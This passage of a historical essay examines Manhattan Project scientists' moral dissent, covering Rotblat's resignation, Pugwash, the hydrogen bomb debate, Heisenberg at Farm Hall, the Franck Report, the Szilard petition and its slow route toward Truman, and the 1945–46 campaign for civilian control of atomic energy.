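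Germany's surrender in May 1945 is a fair test of whether more scientists would have left Los Alamos if Rotblat had been free to tell them why he was leaving. Everyone there then knew that there would be no German bomb, and historians know of nobody who left because of it. Rotblat's list of his colleagues' reasons for staying helps explain why. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. These people were the minority who worried at all, and the rest were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. The surrender does not settle the question, though, because a respected colleague's departure might have influenced people in a way that the news did not.

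The cyclotron group that Rotblat had worked in held a meeting on the question soon after he left. Its leader, Robert Wilson, had been a pacifist before the war. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, he recalled putting up notices for a discussion of the "Impact of the Gadget" some time between January and April 1945. Oppenheimer warned him that it would get him into trouble with the security officers, but came anyway and dominated the discussion. About twenty people asked why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer pointed out that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations. The group decided to carry on because they agreed that a peace made in ignorance of the bomb would be a bad one, and that the military might keep the weapon secret unless somebody demonstrated it.

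Rotblat had thought about this question for a year and might have argued with Oppenheimer if he had stayed. He might not have persuaded anyone, and persuading twenty people would not have stopped the project. But if his departure affected dissent at Los Alamos in 1945, it probably did so by removing a dissenter.

Rotblat's departure took forty years to become a precedent. The order to keep quiet explains only the first part of that silence. Rotblat told Sherwin that for a long time he hadn't wanted to discuss it, and that he wrote the 1985 article because John Holdren, an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pressed him to. Greg Mitchell, who was editing the antinuclear magazine *Nuclear Times* in 1985, wrote in *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle* (2023) that he had never heard of Rotblat until he received the article. If the editor of an antinuclear magazine did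 not know the story, very few young physicists choosing a job in the 1950s or 1960s can have known it.

People now cite him. Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists' Moral and Ethical Responsibilities* presents him as an example to scientists offered military funding, who would risk far less by refusing. Nobody has counted how many have followed his example.

### What he did with his freedom

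Rotblat took up medical physics after the war and spent the rest of his life campaigning, with mixed success. He proposed a moratorium on research related to nuclear weapons, but left-wing physicists, including Patrick Blackett and Cecil Powell, opposed it most harshly because it would have left the United States with a monopoly. In 1946 he helped to set up the Atomic Scientists' Association. He recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Physics Today, 2001) that when Britain decided to make its own bomb, the association's better-connected vice-presidents blocked almost any statement against nuclear weapons. The association dissolved in 1959.

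Rotblat's work on fallout had a clearer result. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and radioactive dust fell on a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone. Rotblat explained the new weapon on BBC television, where he met the philosopher Bertrand Russell. A few months later, a Japanese scientist who had analysed the dust gave him the results. Brown reports that about 60% of the dust was rare-earth isotopes, from which Rotblat inferred that most of the energy had come from fission. The bomb must therefore have had three stages (fission, fusion, then fission again), and the last stage explained the enormous fallout. American officials were trying to conceal this. Rotblat published his finding in 1955 despite official opposition, without using anything he had learned at Los Alamos.

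No serving weapons scientist could have published that report, but it did not change British policy. The Cabinet was secretly deciding to build a hydrogen bomb at about the time the report came out, and went ahead.

Rotblat shared his findings with Russell, who became increasingly alarmed. Russell drafted a statement on the danger of thermonuclear war, which Albert Einstein signed in the last days of his life. Nine others also signed, including Rotblat. At the launch of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July 1955, Russell asked Rotblat to take the chair in case reporters had technical questions. Rotblat was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project. He was useful that day because he had joined the project, and he would have been just as qualified if he had stayed until Hiroshima.

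The manifesto called for a conference of scientists, and 22 scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957. Rotblat had planned the agenda with Eugene Rabinowitch, a chemist from the project's Chicago laboratory. Rabinowitch stayed on the project after Rotblat left in 1944, wrote most of the Franck Report against using the bomb on Japanese cities, and edited the *Bulletin* from 1945 until he died in 1973. If a man who stayed could do as much as Rotblat to start Pugwash, leaving the bomb project seven months early can't have been necessary for it. Girlando notes that many scientists left when the project reorganised for peacetime, and they were as free to campaign as Rotblat was.

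Leaving may have changed Rotblat himself. It is plausible that acting alone on his conviction once made him readier to act on it for another sixty years, but nothing in the record can confirm this.

### How far Pugwash deserves credit for arms control

The 2009 biography says that Pugwash was instrumental in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and that it helped with the 1972 treaties on biological weapons and missile defences. It credits Rotblat personally with these achievements. *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), Times Higher Education's review of Brown's biography, is more restrained. It counts Rotblat among the few physicists who influenced what governments did about disarmament, but describes Pugwash as sometimes poorly led.

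The test ban shows how hard it is to assign credit. At a Pugwash conference in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that could detect underground explosions without foreign inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. The path from a private meeting to a head of government is unusually clear here. But the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow in addition to the stations, and the treaty they signed did not cover underground tests, which the stations were meant to detect. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout had also pushed both leaders towards an agreement.

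Pugwash probably made some agreements easier to reach by giving scientists from both sides a way to talk when their governments would not. Rotblat contributed to that. In 1960 the Soviet government invited Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow, and some members of its committee were inclined to accept. Rotblat argued that joining a propaganda exercise would discredit them in the West, and he prevailed. Alexander Topchiev, who had formally presented the invitation, privately thanked him for opposing it. Without Rotblat, Pugwash might have lost its credibility in the West three years before the test ban.

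### Whether he was the only one

Writers on Rotblat usually call him the only scientist to leave the bomb project on moral grounds. The careful ones qualify the claim, Bernstein with "as far as I know" and Mitchell with "apparently". They are right to, because Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason, and there may have been others. The official explanation for his own departure was personal, so a historian relying on it would not have counted him. Anyone else who left for reasons of conscience could have given a similar excuse, or received the same order, and never written an article about it.

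More scientists refused to join in the first place. Watkins (2011), in *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb*, names four.

- Max Born, a German refugee in Edinburgh and one of the founders of quantum mechanics, turned down the British bomb project. He hated the Nazis but thought it detestable to fight them by killing civilians.
- Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission, refused to join the British scientists going to Los Alamos.
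- Franco Rasetti had worked in Rome with Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor. He objected to using nuclear research for war.
- Leon Katz, a Canadian physicist, worked on naval guns but declined an offer to work on the bomb.

Sources differ on whether Meitner was ever asked to work on the bomb. Today in Science History dates her refusal to 1943 and quotes her answer, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!", from Ruth Sime's biography. *A Review Essay*, which discusses Patricia Rife's biography, implies that nobody asked her but adds that she would surely have said no. Either way, the British team went without her. According to uniFOKUS's *A nuclear explosion in the soul*, Rasetti turned down an offer with a very attractive salary in an office at the University of Montreal in September 1942, when he was legally an enemy alien. Bruno Pontecorvo, another member of Fermi's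 old group in Rome, joined the Montreal laboratory the following year.

None of these refusals seems to have delayed the American bomb. By the time Meitner and Rasetti refused, they had already published what the project most needed from them. Watkins points out that nobody could have built the bomb if every scientist had refused, but each scientist was deciding only for themselves.

Born also advised Klaus Fuchs, a younger colleague and fellow German refugee in Edinburgh, to turn the work down as he had. Fuchs joined anyway, went to Los Alamos and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Girlando cites estimates that spies in the project saved the Soviets two years at most. If Fuchs had listened, Born's refusal might have delayed the Soviet bomb.

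Scientists who refuse may also later change their minds. In 1940, Volney Wilson, a pacifist at the University of Chicago, assessed whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Schrader (2006) writes in *Obituary of Volney Colvin Wilson* that he reported that it could, was filled with revulsion, and told his superior he wanted nothing to do with such a project. He went to work on radar, which he thought of as a defence for London. By the end of 1941, world events and his superior's urging had changed his mind. He joined in January 1942 and led the team that built the control and safety systems for the first reactor. Late in 1944, he moved to Los Alamos to work on the timing of the implosion bomb. The project therefore gained a physicist with a troubled conscience for critical work at about the time it lost another, Rotblat, from a side task.

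### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American physicists, above all Edward Teller, wanted to answer with a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful. That October the government's advisory committee on atomic energy, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme. All eight members present agreed. Six wrote that the United States should never build such a weapon. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil but wanted American restraint to depend on other countries promising the same. On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

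This objection came from scientists with about as much influence as scientists could have, and it failed within three months. Several physicists then had to decide whether to refuse the work as well. Fermi, who had called the weapon evil, went to Los Alamos that summer and helped with the calculations for it.

Hans Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the Second World War, and Edward Teller wanted him back to work on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe was tempted, but declined after talking with friends who asked him to imagine the world after a war with such bombs. In early 1950 he campaigned publicly against the weapon. After the Korean War began that June, he agreed to work on it part-time, partly because he hoped to prove that nobody could build one. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked certain to work. Bethe concluded that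 the Soviets could find it too, and spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos. The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb that November.

Teller thought the reluctance of Bethe and others had delayed the hydrogen bomb. In 1954, at the hearing that ended Oppenheimer's government career, he testified that the country could have had the weapon about four years earlier if people like Oppenheimer had given moral support after the war. The hearing board also concluded that the opposition had delayed the start of a concerted effort. Teller had trouble recruiting, but he found some good people, including John Wheeler, who broke off a year in Paris to join him.

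Bethe disagreed in a history of the hydrogen bomb that he wrote in 1954 and published in 1982. He argued that the project had been held up by the lack of an idea. Calculations by Ulam and others showed in 1950 that Teller's original design did not work, and hiring more people to develop it would have produced a bigger failure. Other testimony supports him. Sherwin told Rotblat in 1989 that Lee DuBridge, who sat on Oppenheimer's committee, remembered the design looking worse with each of Teller's progress reports in the late 1940s.

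Bethe is more convincing about the period after January 1950 than about the years before it. Once the right idea existed, the United States had a working device in about twenty months, which suggests the project was not short of physicists. In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee had guessed that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, and it took three. But the project needed the right idea first, and someone like Bethe might have seen what was wrong with Teller's design in 1947 if he had been working on it full-time, though nobody can say how likely that was. The refusals after Truman's order probably delayed the bomb by months at most, while the general lack of interest between 1946 and 1949 may have delayed it by more. Only some of that lack of interest came from conscience, because most physicists just wanted to get back to their universities.

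Bethe was never quite sure he had been right to join. At the 1954 hearing he said he still felt he might have done the wrong thing. Years later he said that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that he had hoped to be a force for disarmament from inside. He added that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

In 1958 Bethe led the government panel that studied a nuclear test ban, and its work led to technical talks with the Soviets that year. Rotblat was working towards the same treaty through Pugwash. Bethe had access to the president's advisers because he had built the weapons, and he may well have had more influence on the test ban than Rotblat. This is some support for staying on a project, but Bethe was already famous in 1949, and Eisenhower's advisers might have consulted him even if he had never worked on the hydrogen bomb. In 1995, aged 89, he called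 on scientists everywhere to stop developing nuclear weapons.

### Whether German physicists held back

If German physicists deliberately kept a bomb from Hitler, they achieved more than anyone else in this history. The journalist Thomas Powers made the fullest case that they did, in *Heisenberg's War* (1993). He argued that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German uranium project, stressed the difficulties to officials and withheld what might have encouraged them. His best evidence is that Fritz Reiche, a physicist escaping from Berlin, carried a message to America in 1941 that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work as much as possible. It also helps his case that Heisenberg seems to have known a bomb would not need tons of uranium, since in 1942 he reportedly told officials that one the size of a pineapple could destroy a city.

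The main evidence against Powers comes from secret recordings the British made of Heisenberg and nine other German scientists, whom they held from July 1945 at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. When one of them wondered whether there were microphones, Heisenberg laughed off the idea. On the evening of 6 August they heard about Hiroshima, and Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. He then told Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, that a bomb would need about a ton of the rare isotope uranium-235, many times the true figure. If he had secretly worked out the right figure years before, he had no obvious reason to give a friend the wrong one in private. Eight days later Heisenberg gave the others a lecture with roughly the correct physics. Powers thought this showed that Heisenberg had known all along. Bernstein, who edited the transcripts, thought he was working it out for the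 first time.

The idea of a moral refusal also appears in the transcripts. That same evening Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague of Heisenberg's, suggested that they had failed because the physicists did not want to succeed. Hahn said he did not believe it. Von Weizsäcker also remarked that history would record that the Americans and English had made a bomb while the Germans, under Hitler, had produced a workable engine, meaning a reactor. Critics see this remark as the start of a flattering legend. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) defends him because he did not yet know that the Americans had built reactors too, and says that neither he nor Heisenberg ever claimed moral superiority for not making a bomb. If that is right, it clears them of boasting, but it also weakens the support for Powers.

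Historians such as Mark Walker and David Cassidy attribute Germany's failure to build a bomb to an army decision rather than to the physicists' refusal. Early in 1942, the army reviewed the physicists' broadly accurate reports and decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. It handed the project to civilians, who kept trying to build a reactor until 1945. Heisenberg later said at Farm Hall that the physicists would not have had the courage in 1942 to ask for 120,000 men. Nobody ordered them to build a bomb at full speed, so they never had to decide whether to refuse.

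Even if Heisenberg deliberately slowed the German bomb project, it probably made little difference. The American project had far more money and was safe from bombing, yet it finished only after Germany had surrendered. Rotblat drew the same conclusion from what he saw at Los Alamos. The German government had also driven out many of its best physicists. An eager Heisenberg might have persuaded it to spend much more, but he would still have had to build factories under Allied air raids.

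Hidden reluctance also does nothing to slow the other side. According to Rotblat's later account, the German project was practically dead by 1942, but he and many of his colleagues were still working on the bomb in 1944 because they feared a German one. In 1941 the Americans heard through Reiche that Heisenberg was supposedly delaying the German work, but the message included a warning that he could not resist his orders forever and advice to hurry.

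## Dissent from inside the wartime bomb project: the Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, but most of the scientists known to have objected to the bomb during the war stayed on the project and put their objections in writing. Nearly all of these written objections came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, known as the Met Lab, and its sister laboratory at Oak Ridge. The Met Lab had built the first reactor and worked out how to make plutonium. Byers (2002) writes in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* that the Met Lab had largely solved its main problems by 1945, while Los Alamos was racing to finish the weapons. The Met Lab scientists therefore had the most time to think about the bomb, but the project no longer needed their work much.

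Physicists first tried appealing to political leaders. In 1944 Niels Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill and urged them to bring the Soviet Union into a plan for controlling atomic energy. Roosevelt was sympathetic but Churchill was angry, and that September the two leaders signed a note rejecting the idea. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had drafted Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt about a possible bomb, wrote a memorandum for the president in March 1945. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter introducing Szilard unopened on his desk. Truman's office sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard recalled that Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Soviets more manageable in Eastern Europe.

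### The Franck Report

That spring Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and science administrators, to advise on atomic energy. On 1 June it agreed that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, the director of the Met Lab, briefed his senior staff the next day. Byers thinks Compton told them about the committee but not its advice, whereas according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), he reported its conclusions.

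Seven Met Lab scientists finished a reply on 11 June. James Franck, who had left his post in Germany in 1933, chaired the group. The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard. Rabinowitch, the main author, later credited Franck and Szilard with the report's emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began *The Franck Report* by arguing that the United States could not stay safe by keeping the bomb to itself. Scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics, and the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land, so it was very likely to have uranium. A larger American stockpile would not help much, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities. The seven scientists concluded that the United States needed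 an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. The only alternative they saw was to scatter the country's industry and population so widely that no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking.

The seven opposed a surprise attack because an agreement would require trust. Other countries would find it hard to believe that the United States sincerely wanted to abolish an indiscriminate weapon it had secretly built and suddenly used. The report therefore proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. The United States might still use the bomb on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

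The seven also considered what to do if no agreement was possible. They thought even a demonstration might then be a mistake, because the arms race would begin no later than the next morning, and that the United States would do better to keep quiet and extend its lead. Readers could therefore conclude that an early surprise attack was unwise whether they were hopeful or pessimistic about the Soviet Union.

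The Franck Report suggested that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. But a demonstration might not have prevented the arms race. Soviet scientists had been working on a bomb since 1943, with help from spies, so Stalin already knew that his allies were building one without telling him, and the United States had less trust to lose than the report assumed.

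### What the War Department heard

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, officials falsely told him that Stimson was away. Compton sent the report to Stimson's office with a covering memorandum, which criticised it for not mentioning that holding back might lengthen the war and cost lives, or that the world might not make the sacrifices needed for peace unless it saw the bomb used in war. The report had in fact discussed saving American lives, and argued that a loss of international confidence might outweigh this benefit.

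Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that Compton also left out the conditions under which the seven would have accepted an attack. Two weeks later, George Harrison summarised the report for Stimson, his boss, as rejecting any use of the bomb against an enemy country at that time. If Stimson relied on these summaries, he was considering a more extreme proposal than the one Franck had brought to Washington.

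Compton then helped to judge the proposal he had just criticised, as a member of the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the radiation laboratory at Berkeley. On 16 June the panel advised, in *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), that it could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

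The panel's advice was about a page long. It did not discuss where a demonstration might take place, what would happen if the bomb failed, or how many bombs would be left. The four physicists added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems, although whether a demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender was such a problem. They may not have been unanimous. On 9 August the physicist Karl Darrow wrote that Lawrence said he had favoured a demonstration and that the panel had argued about it for an hour. Lawrence later partly denied this and said the discussion had taken perhaps ten minutes.

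The Interim Committee confirmed its advice on 21 June, but it accepted another of the panel's suggestions and recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the bomb before the United States used it. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, notes that many scientists wanted this, whether or not they agreed with Franck. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin that he had a new weapon of unusual force, but not what it was, which was much less openness than Bohr and Franck wanted.

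### The two versions of Szilard's petition

Szilard decided to bypass the War Department and petition the president. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, which he sent with his draft to colleagues at other sites, he admitted that the chance of influencing events might be small but thought it still mattered for a large number of scientists to go on record. He wrote that Americans were blaming ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that those Germans would have risked their lives by protesting, whereas the scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure.

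*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), in its draft of 3 July, described atomic bombs as mainly a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities". It compared the American bombing of Japan with the German bombing of England, which Americans had condemned a few years before. It asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs in that phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it.

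Szilard rewrote the petition to win more support. The final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dropped the passages on ruthlessness and added a warning that American cities would be in constant danger if rival powers acquired the bomb. It asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. If Japan did refuse, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

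Kirstein argues that the two versions of the petition hardly differ in substance, and that historians have been wrong to treat either as outright opposition to the bomb. He is right that the body of the draft allowed for an attack if Japan rejected published terms. But only the final version included this exception in its closing request to the president, so the two requests would have seemed quite different to him if he had read only the last paragraph.

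Seventy people signed the final version, including Szilard and Eugene Wigner, who had led the design of the Hanford reactors. Szilard usually gave the number as 67, probably because the signatures were spread over several copies. In his memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest, a chemist who signed at Oak Ridge, counts 18 names there on a petition of 13 July and at least 67 on another that asked for a demonstration first. The three petitions together had about 155 signatures. Two other Oak Ridge scientists, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counterpetition that accused Szilard of endangering security and urged the government to use the bomb.

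### Teller and Oppenheimer

Szilard asked Edward Teller to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Teller refused. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), he wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He thought the best hope was to get the facts before the public so that everyone would see that another war would be fatal, and that using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to do this. He argued that scientists had no special right to decide how to use the weapon just because they happened to have invented it. He said that if Szilard's moral objections convinced him, he would stop working rather than start protesting.

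Teller later gave a different account in his memoirs. According to Thomsen's summary in *Physics and Military Research*, Teller at first agreed with Szilard, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should leave such questions to people with more political experience. The 1945 letter does not mention Oppenheimer, and Gest reports that the historian Martin Sherwin found evidence that Teller and Oppenheimer had never disagreed about this.

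Sources also differ on what Oppenheimer did. Kirstein says he blocked the petition at Los Alamos, while Gest found no ban and thinks he only talked Teller out of circulating it. Either way, the petition gathered no signatures at Los Alamos, where the bombs were being finished. Oppenheimer's reported argument fits badly with his own conduct, since less than three weeks earlier he had signed the Scientific Panel's advice to use the bomb.

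### What the Chicago scientists wanted

Compton asked Farrington Daniels, a chemist who had become the Met Lab's director under him, to find out what its scientists thought. Daniels gave section chiefs five options to show to members of their groups, and 150 people voted. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these results:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
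| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
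| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The published copy gives the date of the poll as Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places the poll before the Trinity test of 16 July, so Thursday 12 July is more likely. About two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled took part.

People have added up the same votes differently. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, General Groves's deputy, combined the top two rows and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. In 1960, U.S. News & World Report combined the middle two rows, both demonstration options, and found 72% in favour of a demonstration followed by another chance to surrender. Greg Mitchell's *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings* puts support for a demonstration at over 80%, which requires adding the 11% who would have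 withheld military use altogether.

The disagreement is over what 69 people understood by "a military demonstration in Japan". Kirstein notes that the phrase could mean an attack on an isolated military target with few civilians nearby, but that officials often used it as a euphemism for bombing a city. Compton had used it in roughly the latter sense in his June memorandum. If the voters read it his way, most of them accepted something like Hiroshima followed by a pause. If they imagined a remote naval base, 85% wanted something milder than what happened. Under either reading, few voters wanted to leave the method entirely to the military, and even fewer wanted no military use at all. Szilard's proposal to publish surrender terms first was not among the options.

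### How the petition stopped short of Truman

Colleagues persuaded Szilard to send the petition through official channels. He put the signed copy in a sealed envelope and asked that only someone authorised to open the president's mail should open it. It then moved slowly:

- On 19 July Szilard gave the papers to Compton.
- On 24 July Compton sent them to Nichols with his own summary and the poll results.
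- On 25 July Nichols forwarded them to Groves. On the same day the War Department ordered the air force to drop the first bomb as soon as weather allowed after about 3 August.
- On 1 August Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's office, where Harrison put them in a secret file.
- On 6 August the United States bombed Hiroshima.

Nichols had recommended sending the papers on to the president "with the proper comments", but Groves kept them for a week. Nichols thought forwarding them would encourage scientists with political ideas to keep to official channels, and he told Groves that the petitions as a whole supported the existing plans.

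In May 1946 Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, wrote that the petition had gone no further because the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the president was out of the country. The last reason is weak, because a courier could have taken the petition to Truman. *Department of the Army Files* contains a telegram from the end of July 1945 in which Stimson told Truman that he needed approval for the public statement about the bomb by 1 August and was sending a draft by special courier.

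It is much less clear that the petition would have changed Truman's mind. On 26 July the Allies published the Potsdam Declaration, which set out terms for Japan, and the Japanese government publicly dismissed it two days later. The declaration did not mention an atomic bomb or what would happen to the emperor, so the signers could have complained that the terms lacked detail. But if Truman had read the petition on 1 August, he could reasonably have thought that he had already done what the signers asked.

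### Why they failed

The scientists' objections came late. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Stimson briefed Truman on the Interim Committee's consensus on 6 June, five days before Franck's committee finished its report. A military committee had discussed a Japanese fleet as the first target as early as May 1943, and Groves wrote in April 1945 that the target had always been Japan. The biographer Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans. Sherwin and Gar Alperovitz think Truman made a real choice, but even on their view he mostly heard from people who had already made up their minds.

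Secrecy slowed the dissenters. The Army ordered younger scientists at Chicago to meet only in twos and threes, and banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. Groves was also looking for a way to act against Szilard. On 4 July 1945 he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asking what Szilard had said to him in 1943. Cherwell replied that Szilard had been almost rude in refusing to discuss secrets (Groves and Lindemann, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*).

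The people the scientists criticised also controlled how that criticism was passed on. Compton directed the laboratory, wrote the memorandum that introduced the Franck Report, sat on the panel that rejected its main proposal, ordered the poll and summarised the petition. He may have been sincere each time, but nobody who disagreed with him wrote a competing summary. His panel also made it easy for officials to answer later objections by saying that the scientists had already spoken.

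Removing these obstacles might not have been enough, because critics with better access also failed. Bohr had spoken to both heads of government, and Szilard to Byrnes. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, belonged to the Interim Committee itself. On 27 June he wrote a memorandum asking for a warning to Japan two or three days before any attack, and Harrison sent it to Stimson the next day. Bard left his post on 1 July. Gest repeats an account in which Bard then put his case to Truman in person, but Burr notes that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment records support his denial. Neither his memorandum nor his departure changed the plan, so there is little reason to think a physicist's memorandum would have done better, even with a friendlier covering note.

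### If they had resigned together

If everyone who signed Szilard's petition or the Oak Ridge ones had resigned in June 1945 instead, they might have reached people who ignored petitions. But their resignations would have had almost no effect on the schedule, because the work had moved on from their laboratories. At least two of the Chicago signers could not have resigned anyway, because they were soldiers in the Army's technical detachment, as were many of the staff at Los Alamos.

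A walkout at Los Alamos that June would have done more, but it probably would not have stopped the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, Groves (1945) had told Stimson in April that a uranium bomb of the simpler gun type would be ready by about 1 August and did not need a full test. The main task left was to finish enriching the uranium, which factory workers at Oak Ridge were doing. A walkout was more likely to delay the plutonium bomb, because Los Alamos still had to test its implosion design. If that test had slipped by two months, the United States would have had only one bomb in early August, since Groves did not expect a second gun-type bomb until later in the year, and Nagasaki might not have been bombed. Historians still argue about whether Japan would have surrendered in August after one atomic bomb and a Soviet declaration of war.

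The same people could have caused a much longer delay by leaving in June 1944. Los Alamos was discovering that the gun design would not work with plutonium, and it reorganised that August to concentrate on implosion, which nobody yet knew how to do. The Hanford reactors had not started, and when the first one unexpectedly shut down in September, physicists who understood its design were needed to find out why. Losing several dozen of these people at once, along with what they knew about each other's work, could have set the plutonium bomb back by many months. Even the uranium bomb might have been delayed, since the enrichment plants were in serious trouble that summer.

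Hardly anyone wanted to leave in June 1944. The Allies had just landed in Normandy, and most scientists still believed they were racing Germany. IEER's *Always the Target* reports that Los Alamos scientists had no idea that planners had apparently ruled out Germany as the first target a year earlier. The Alsos mission didn't get firm evidence that there was no German bomb until November. By the time scientists had good reason to resign, their resignations would have delayed the project much less than in June.

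Perhaps for a short time in the winter of 1944–45, some people knew that the German bomb project had failed while implosion was still uncertain. Rotblat left during that winter, and Robert Wilson's group at Los Alamos held its meeting. If twenty people working on implosion had resigned, the plutonium bomb might have been delayed by weeks or months, but Wilson's group mostly measured nuclear properties, and it decided to carry on.

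A credible threat to resign might have achieved more than actual resignations. On 31 May the Interim Committee discussed "undesirable scientists" and agreed that they could not be dismissed until the bomb had been tested or used, which suggests some nervousness about trouble before then. If the division leaders at Los Alamos had jointly told Stimson that they would stop work unless he heard the case for a demonstration, he would probably have heard it. Franck did not get a meeting with him. However, those leaders did not agree with Franck, and an agreement among scientists was hard to arrange even in peacetime. Cherwell recalled Szilard proposing before the war that scientists should refuse to apply chain reactions to weapons. In 1939 Szilard could not get physicists in the United States, Britain and France to agree even to stop publishing on chain reactions.

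### The campaign of 1945–46

Within three months of Hiroshima, many of the same scientists were lobbying Congress, with far more success. In October 1945 supporters of the War Department introduced the May-Johnson bill. It would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission on which serving military officers could sit, and made researchers liable to long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. The House Military Affairs Committee planned only one day of hearings on the bill.

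Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos had been forming associations since the summer. They protested to newspapers and members of Congress, and the committee held another day of hearings, at which Szilard testified. The associations then formed a national federation with an office in Washington. Truman's support for the bill faded. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative that gave control to full-time civilian commissioners, and Truman backed it early in 1946. He signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, a year after the Szilard petition reached Stimson's office.

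In January 1946, Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the Franck Report, apparently to show that scientists had recognised the political problems before anyone dropped an atomic bomb (Wellerstein, 2012, *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*). The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it that May, after the Army had removed several passages. In one deleted sentence, the scientists had warned that surprise use might lead other nations to see the United States as "a nascent Germany". When Szilard tried to publish his petition in August 1945, an officer told him that readers might conclude there had been dissension on the project. The Army kept the petition secret until 1958.

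The scientists won only part of what they wanted. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, the Senate gave the military a formal advisory role and kept strict secrecy, with the death penalty for the worst offences. The Act also ended most atomic cooperation with Britain. The scientists also had help in defeating the May-Johnson bill. Some of Truman's own advisers disliked it, several senators wanted their own committee to handle the subject, and church groups and trade unions supported civilian control. The scientists' clearest contribution was to stop the House committee from rushing the bill through in October, which gave the other opponents time to organise.

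### What had changed

On 12 August 1945 the government released the Smyth Report, an official technical history of the bomb project that also showed scientists what they were allowed to discuss. By the summer of 1946, only about 2% of Americans had not heard of the atomic bomb, according to Eberhart (2020). Reporters wanted to interview the people who had built it.

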